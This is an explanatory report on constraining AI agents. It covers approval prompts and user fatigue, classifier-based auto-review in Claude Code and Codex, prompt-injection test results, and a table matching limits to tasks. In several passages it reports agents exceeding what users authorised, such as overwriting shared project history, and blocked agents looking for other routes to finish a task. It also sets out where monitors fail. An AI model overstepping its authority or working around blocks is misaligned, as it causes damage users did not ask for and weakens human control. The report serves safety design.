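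So a limit can make an agent more useful, much as a few well-designed queries work better than free-form analysis code in diagnosis. But Bracciale and colleagues had to write and test the software that handles the requests beforehand, and it can only do what they anticipated. They expect a lower-level interface to work better for tasks such as tuning how the network routes traffic. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the fixed format from the effects of the automatic checks and reversal, or of sending the requests by a route the faults didn't affect.

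None of the 88 runs damaged another customer's service, whichever interface the agent used. Bracciale and colleagues credit the network's isolation, which kept each customer's traffic separate, and the agents' tendency to give up when they got stuck. They didn't test a network without isolation, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. The agents did no damage even without the blocklist, so the results don't show that blocklists are ineffective. The researchers expect a blocklist to matter where customers share one set of rules that a careless command could erase.

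Zero accidents in a small sample is weak evidence of safety. If the true accident rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n, which engineers call the rule of three. With 88 clean runs, the accident rate could still be as high as 3.4%. Network operators want a rate closer to one in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 clean runs to show.

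### Asking a person each time

Most companies have relied on approval prompts, in which the harness shows the user a command and waits for a yes or no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 systems and found that most require approval for each command or call. Others require it once for a whole plan, or only when the agent tries to leave its sandbox.

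An approval prompt is very close to Karnofsky's tool AI because the model proposes an action and a person decides whether it runs. Records of how people respond to these prompts are therefore the best available test of Gwern's prediction that users will stop checking.

Anthropic's engineers reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a figure of 97% in August. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because an attentive user would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests they read plans more closely, although people also reject plans because they want a different design.

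An experiment that planted a dangerous command gives clearer evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who were told they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

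Fatigue can explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but not why five out of six testers approved a dangerous command near the start. They may have brought the habit from their own work, or found the commands hard to interpret. They also had less to lose than most developers, since the project wasn't theirs. The 13.6% is probably too low for an engineer looking after a live database.

A safeguard that asks for approval less often can stop more dangerous commands. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that asks five times with one that asks hundreds of times, so often that the reviewer is clicking without reading when the dangerous request arrives. Suppose the first uses a filter to choose which commands to ask about, and the second asks about every command. At the testers' rates, the second stops 5% of dangerous commands once the user has tired, while the first stops 17% of the dangerous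 commands its filter picks out. The first therefore stops more overall if its filter picks out more than 5/17, or about 29%, of the dangerous commands.

Letting users write rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who wrote their own policies blocked fewer unwanted actions than people who decided case by case. Of the 148 unwanted actions that agents carried out under these policies, only 15 ran automatically. Users approved the other 133 when prompted, because their rules required the system to ask.

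Frequent prompts also lead people to remove the limit altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode with no permission prompts. Of the 290 cases in the file-damage reports, 80 involved actions that the user had set the agent to approve automatically. *Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that practitioners' repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines more than growing trust, and recommends that prompts show whether the user could undo the action.

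### Letting a classifier approve

AI companies have started using a second model, instead of a person, to review agents' requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's version for Codex. The agent works freely inside its sandbox, and a separate reviewing agent decides on any request to act outside it. The agent has the same permissions as it would with a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and that the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the requests it reviews.

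Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. It lets the agent read and search files without review. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project without review, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. A classifier examines most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, and it reasons about the action at length only if that decision is to block.

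The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. This prevents the agent from persuading it to make a bad decision, and keeps instructions planted in a web page from reaching it. However, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a value came from, such as whether an agent that cancels job "abc123" looked up that name or invented it.

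In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Because there were so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could be from about 9% to 30%.

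In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For instance, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Someone else could make the same mistake, but the user who gave the instruction probably wouldn't.

The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. It blocked 800 that the tester had approved and allowed only 6 that the tester had refused. If these rates held in ordinary use and one command in 100,000 was destructive, approval by people like the testers would reduce the chance of at least one accident in 100,000 commands from 63% to 58%. The classifier would reduce it to 10%, or to 16% if it missed 17% of destructive commands.

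Anthropic's other results suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Apollo Research also tested the classifier by inserting artificial dangers into real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements.

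Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions. None of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. But the same attacks almost never worked on the latest Claude models without auto mode either (0.09% on average), so the test is little evidence of how much protection the classifier adds for them. The results for Codex are more informative. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.0% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.8% when OpenAI's reviewer checked its actions.

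A block works only if the harness enforces it. Jarmak warns that a review can record a rejection while leaving the action possible, as the "freeze" at Replit did. Blocked agents tend to look for another way to do the task. Claude Code therefore tells the agent not to work around a block, and asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

These classifiers do the job Bengio and colleagues wanted a guardrail to do, but they are ordinary language models and may share the agent's blind spots. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, though its own results suggest that a tired reviewer may catch very little. The advice makes more sense if the reviewer sees only a few important requests, each with a list of its effects.

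### Matching limits to the task

What an agent can reach and who approves its actions are separate choices. An agent that runs any command without approval may be quite safe in a disposable container with no credentials, while an agent with a company-wide token may be dangerous even if someone approves every step.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The harness always blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The table applies this approach to four kinds of work. The table is a judgement based on the evidence above, since no study has compared these complete arrangements.

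| Task | What the agent can reach | What it does without asking | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | A container with a copy of the project and access to approved package sites | Edits files, runs tests and other commands | Whether to merge the change |
| Data analysis | A copy of the data without unneeded personal details, and no open internet | Runs queries and scripts within time and memory limits | Whether to share the results outside the company |
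| Diagnosis | Read-only access to metrics, traces, logs and settings, but not passwords | Runs queries that won't overload the system | Whether to act on the diagnosis |
| Live repair | An account limited to the affected service, with backups out of reach | A few reversible operations that have worked before | Deletions, changes to the database and changes to permissions, after a dry run |

The limits in the first three rows reduce an agent's usefulness only slightly. A coding agent can run everything it needs inside a container, and an analyst's agent rarely needs the original database. A diagnosis agent cannot repair the fault itself, but it can hand over a repair plan with the supporting evidence.

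Limits do the most harm during live repair, because users wait while the engineer reads the request. Undo and retry can make some repairs safe enough to automate, but not those that send emails or charge customers.

Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, so that a good record at restarting services doesn't earn it permission to change databases. By the rule of three, the shop would need about 300 restarts without an accident to show that fewer than 1% of an agent's restarts go wrong. At three a week, that would take nearly two years, and the company will probably have changed models several times by then, so most of the evidence will have to come from repeated trials on a test copy of the shop.
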